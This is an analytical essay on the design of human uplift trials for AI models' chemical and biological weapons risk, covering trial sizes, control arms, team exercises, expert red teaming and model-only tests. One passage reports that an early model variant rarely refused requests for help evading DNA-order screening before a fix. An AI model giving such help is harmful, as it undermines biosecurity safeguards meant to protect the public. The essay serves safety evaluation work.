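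This caution was reasonable, because an uplift ratio from such small arms is very uncertain. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 and control scores as plus or minus 13 points without saying what the 13 points represent. If they are standard deviations and each arm had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 times. If they are already 95% intervals, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include the 2.8 limit. If the control average had been 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have exceeded the limit.

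The trial could not have reached the upper limit of five times. The control arm scored 25%, so even perfect plans from every AI user would have produced an uplift of only four times. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a difference of 80 points, since only 75 points remained. A tester who sets a limit as a ratio should check that the expected baseline leaves room to reach it.

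Anthropic considered the trial alongside other evidence. External experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, and the model did much better than its predecessor on automated virology tasks. The trial's result agreed with these findings, but with nine people per arm, it could probably serve only as one piece of evidence among several.

### From individuals to teams

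In the trials with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced novices with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defense. In one trial, the biologists wrote laboratory protocols for a known virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these failures would have ruined the procedure.

Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. But Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable capability at fewer than 1.8 failures, and the best protocol had two.

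Comparisons between models are less certain. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6. They had four days to complete 16 hours of work, while the later participants had three. Anthropic warns that such differences in conditions may explain part of the gap.

Testing people individually made a trial this small feasible. With 12 people using Mythos Preview and six working without AI, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.5 standard deviations. Grouping the same 18 people into teams of three would have left four teams with AI and two without, and raised that minimum to more than three standard deviations.

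In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write scenarios for a catastrophic attack. There was no comparison group working without AI. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders found it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met that standard.

When Anthropic repeated this kind of trial for Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used teams. Each of the five teams had a biologist with a doctorate, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of AI models. RAND had suggested nearly the same three roles three years earlier. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all their plans had critical gaps.

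The two sets of results are hard to compare. The newer teams had a better model, two extra people and a wider range of expertise, and any of these could have improved their plans. No team worked without the model, so the "uplift" was the participants' own estimate, and such estimates proved unreliable in RAND's exercise.

Moving to teams also halved the number of plans, which matters even without a control arm when a tester is looking for at least one dangerous plan. If 10% of individuals could write such a plan with AI, ten people would have a 65% chance of producing at least one. For five teams to have the same chance, each would need about a 19% chance of success. If all five teams failed, the true success rate for teams could still be as high as 45% (one-sided 95% limit), compared with 26% for individuals if all ten failed.

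Anthropic kept a control arm in its chemistry trial, where the participants worked alone. Seven chemists used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls the uplift "significant" but gives no scores, so the word may not mean statistically significant. With groups this small, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 2.2 standard deviations or more.

### Specialists and generalists with the same model

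The most informative team exercise in the Mythos 5 card used a beneficial task. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists.

Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". The company called the exercise the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be approaching the threshold for novel weapons.

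The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. If all six pairs were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Because every pair had AI, the exercise also doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Anthropic had no control arm, so it relied on expert graders to estimate how long the plans would have taken without AI tools. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5, compared with two days with the tools, which would be a speedup of about 36 times. The saving would be large even if the graders were wrong by a factor of five. However, the estimates do not measure the chance that a finished plan would work.

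Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, and the ranking reversed. The two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than the three generalist pairs, although the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, though specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had missed. Together, the exercises suggest that generalists with AI can come close to specialists on this task, but they give no reason to think that generalists are better.

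This design has practical advantages for a tester who wants to study teams. Because the task is beneficial, participants don't have to write an attack plan, and the developer can publish more about what they did. A two-person team also costs less than a three-person one. The same task could provide a proper estimate of team uplift if half the pairs worked without AI. Seven of nine participants in the Mythos 5.1 exercise thought the task would be impossible without the model, so a tester might have to give all the pairs more time or an easier version to avoid a control arm in which everybody fails.

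Anthropic does not say why it moved from individuals to teams, but it is most likely because its threshold for novel weapons describes a team. Of the 37 people in the Mythos 5 exercises described here, 27 worked in teams. If costs depend only on the number of people and results have equal spread, the basic allocation formula would give that split when groups have a little over 60% of the risk weight. But the formula assumes that each design has a control arm, and Anthropic gives no sign of having made such a calculation.

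### Who the thresholds describe and who took part

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers both individuals and groups, but the company's 2025 trial tested only individuals. Strong results from individual novices would have been enough to show that the model crossed the threshold, because a group can usually do anything that one of its members could do alone. Weak results would have left open whether several novices could succeed together.

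Testing individuals was therefore a better basis for Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 than for its decision about Sonnet 4. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because novices working alone had come close to the company's limit. It concluded that Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold without having tested groups of novices. Sonnet 4 also did worse than Opus 4 in expert testing and on automated tasks, which supports the decision but doesn't show what novices can do as a team.

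The gap was wider for more advanced threats. In 2025, Anthropic's next threshold concerned "moderately-resourced state programs", and the company tested for it with automated tasks and expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities. By the time of Mythos Preview, the threshold for novel weapons gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example of an attacker. Anthropic said it was measuring whether the model could match a top research team or a specialized laboratory, but the people in its uplift trials worked alone.

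For Mythos 5, the threshold referred to "a well-resourced team", and Anthropic tested teams. It concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances, but could not replace most world-class specialists. The test matched the threshold only partially, because having five teams write plans could reveal weaknesses in the model's ideas and judgment but not what a funded group would achieve over months in a laboratory. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had no way to check whether the biological designs would work.

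The main mismatch between OpenAI's threshold and its tests is in the skill of the people involved rather than their number. Its High threshold concerns help to novices, so a trial with novices would be the most direct test. But the overview in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card for a 2025 product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, lists seven biological and chemical evaluations, all of which test the model alone or ask experts to assess it. For example, seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards, then estimated how much it would help different kinds of users.

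Those experts expected the largest benefits for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgment. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model crossed the High threshold but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. After that decision, a novice trial would have had little value for that release, although it could still have helped OpenAI decide later whether to keep the safeguards.

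### Expert judgment and model-only tests

Expert red teaming uses people but does not measure uplift as a trial does. Anthropic asks experts to rate a model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, and the median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three, as a sign that the model might have reached the threshold for novel weapons.

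This method is quick and draws on rare knowledge, but individual ratings can differ widely. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3 and the third a 0. The experts also have to guess how a less skilled person would do. One expert who tested Mythos Preview warned that the model may seem most helpful on subjects its users don't know well, partly because they can't recognize its errors.

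Model-only tests have no human user. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran five automated biology evaluations alongside its red teaming and the crop exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, names eight biological and chemical tests. They include laboratory troubleshooting questions and predictions of how proteins and viruses behave, and none appears from its title to be a human trial.

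OpenAI is also trying to automate some of the work people do in uplift studies. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of evaluations for the High and Critical biology thresholds, and more tests included for information. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes descriptions of several. In one, the model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments, and in another it has to invent new methods in computational biology. A third simulates several weeks of laboratory work, in which the model has to design experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet know what result on this simulation should cause concern.

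The company also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to play attackers without specialized knowledge, using short, open-ended prompts. They found the model weak at devising new biological threats. This is an inexpensive way to explore what a novice might ask, but experts can't easily set aside what they know. They may recognize a useful answer that a real novice would overlook, or give up on a line of questioning that a novice would pursue.

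### What model-only tests do to the budget

Model-only tests are most useful as a replacement for the AI arm of an individual trial with a written task. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five virus protocols by itself, using software tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for biologists using the same model. All five were at least as good as the median protocol from those biologists. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models alone often outscored novices using them.

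If a model working alone does about as well as a person using it, a tester can save a lot of money by replacing the people in the AI arm with model runs. Suppose a normal trial has two arms of 50 people each. With enough model runs to make their average almost exact, the tester would need only 25 people, all with only the internet, to get the same standard error. The tester could spend the money saved on team exercises or laboratory work.

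Model-only tests measure the difference between a model and a person with the internet. That difference equals uplift only if users neither improve nor worsen the model's work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, it would have overstated the novices' uplift on most tasks. These tests also provide little evidence about what people can do in a laboratory or how a team would divide the work. They are therefore a closer substitute for individual written trials than for team exercises, and as they improve, testers have a reason to shift human studies toward teams and hands-on tasks.

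Release schedules also favor tests without human participants. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how little time outside testers can have. SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. RAND's teams had seven weeks to write their plans, more than twice the 22 days between SecureBio's access and the release.

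Even so, SecureBio's work led OpenAI to change the model. An early variant, tested without OpenAI's external filters, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening, though versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request in the test. A human trial could not have found the problem and led to a fix that quickly, which is a good reason to fund some model-only testing before dividing the remaining budget between individuals and teams.

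Most human studies use individuals, and the extra recruits that teams need for each result are a more likely reason than short deadlines, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said so. A 16-hour writing task takes about as long for a team as for one person if everyone works at the same time, and Anthropic's pairs had the same 16 hours as its individual biologists. Short deadlines mainly discourage long laboratory trials and exercises like RAND's.

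Anthropic says it may omit human trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. It also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary protections are already in place. Both policies follow value-of-information reasoning. They depend on the automated tests being able to detect when a model has become more dangerous, and on the earlier human trial having tested the right kind of attacker. If that trial included only individuals, skipping the next one leaves the uncertainty about groups unchanged.

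### What government testers have done

Governments have published less about how they divide their tests. The clearest examples with human participants are the hacking-skills trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned and the Los Alamos pilot, which tested individuals.

Much of the other work takes place in partnership with developers. In its 2025 system card, Anthropic says it ran no chemical evaluations of its own because it was prioritizing biology. It relied partly on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By June 2026, it had added its own trial with chemists.

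For nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic has left the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Their partnership began in February 2024. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance to protect sensitive information, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agency tested people or only the model, or whether any participants worked in teams.

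Testers have good reason to keep the content of these tests secret, but publishing the number of participants, the size of the teams and whether there was a control arm would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. RAND and Anthropic have published most of these details while keeping the contents of the plans private. If government testers did the same, developers could see which attacker types the agencies had already covered and spend their own money on testing the others.

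Government laboratories may also be better able than companies to run team exercises. They employ specialists with security clearances, some of whom already work together, and they could test several companies' models with the same staff and scenarios. Los Alamos has shown that a laboratory can recruit participants from its own employees. An exercise with 14 teams per arm would be a large commitment for one company's release, but more reasonable if several developers and a government used the results.
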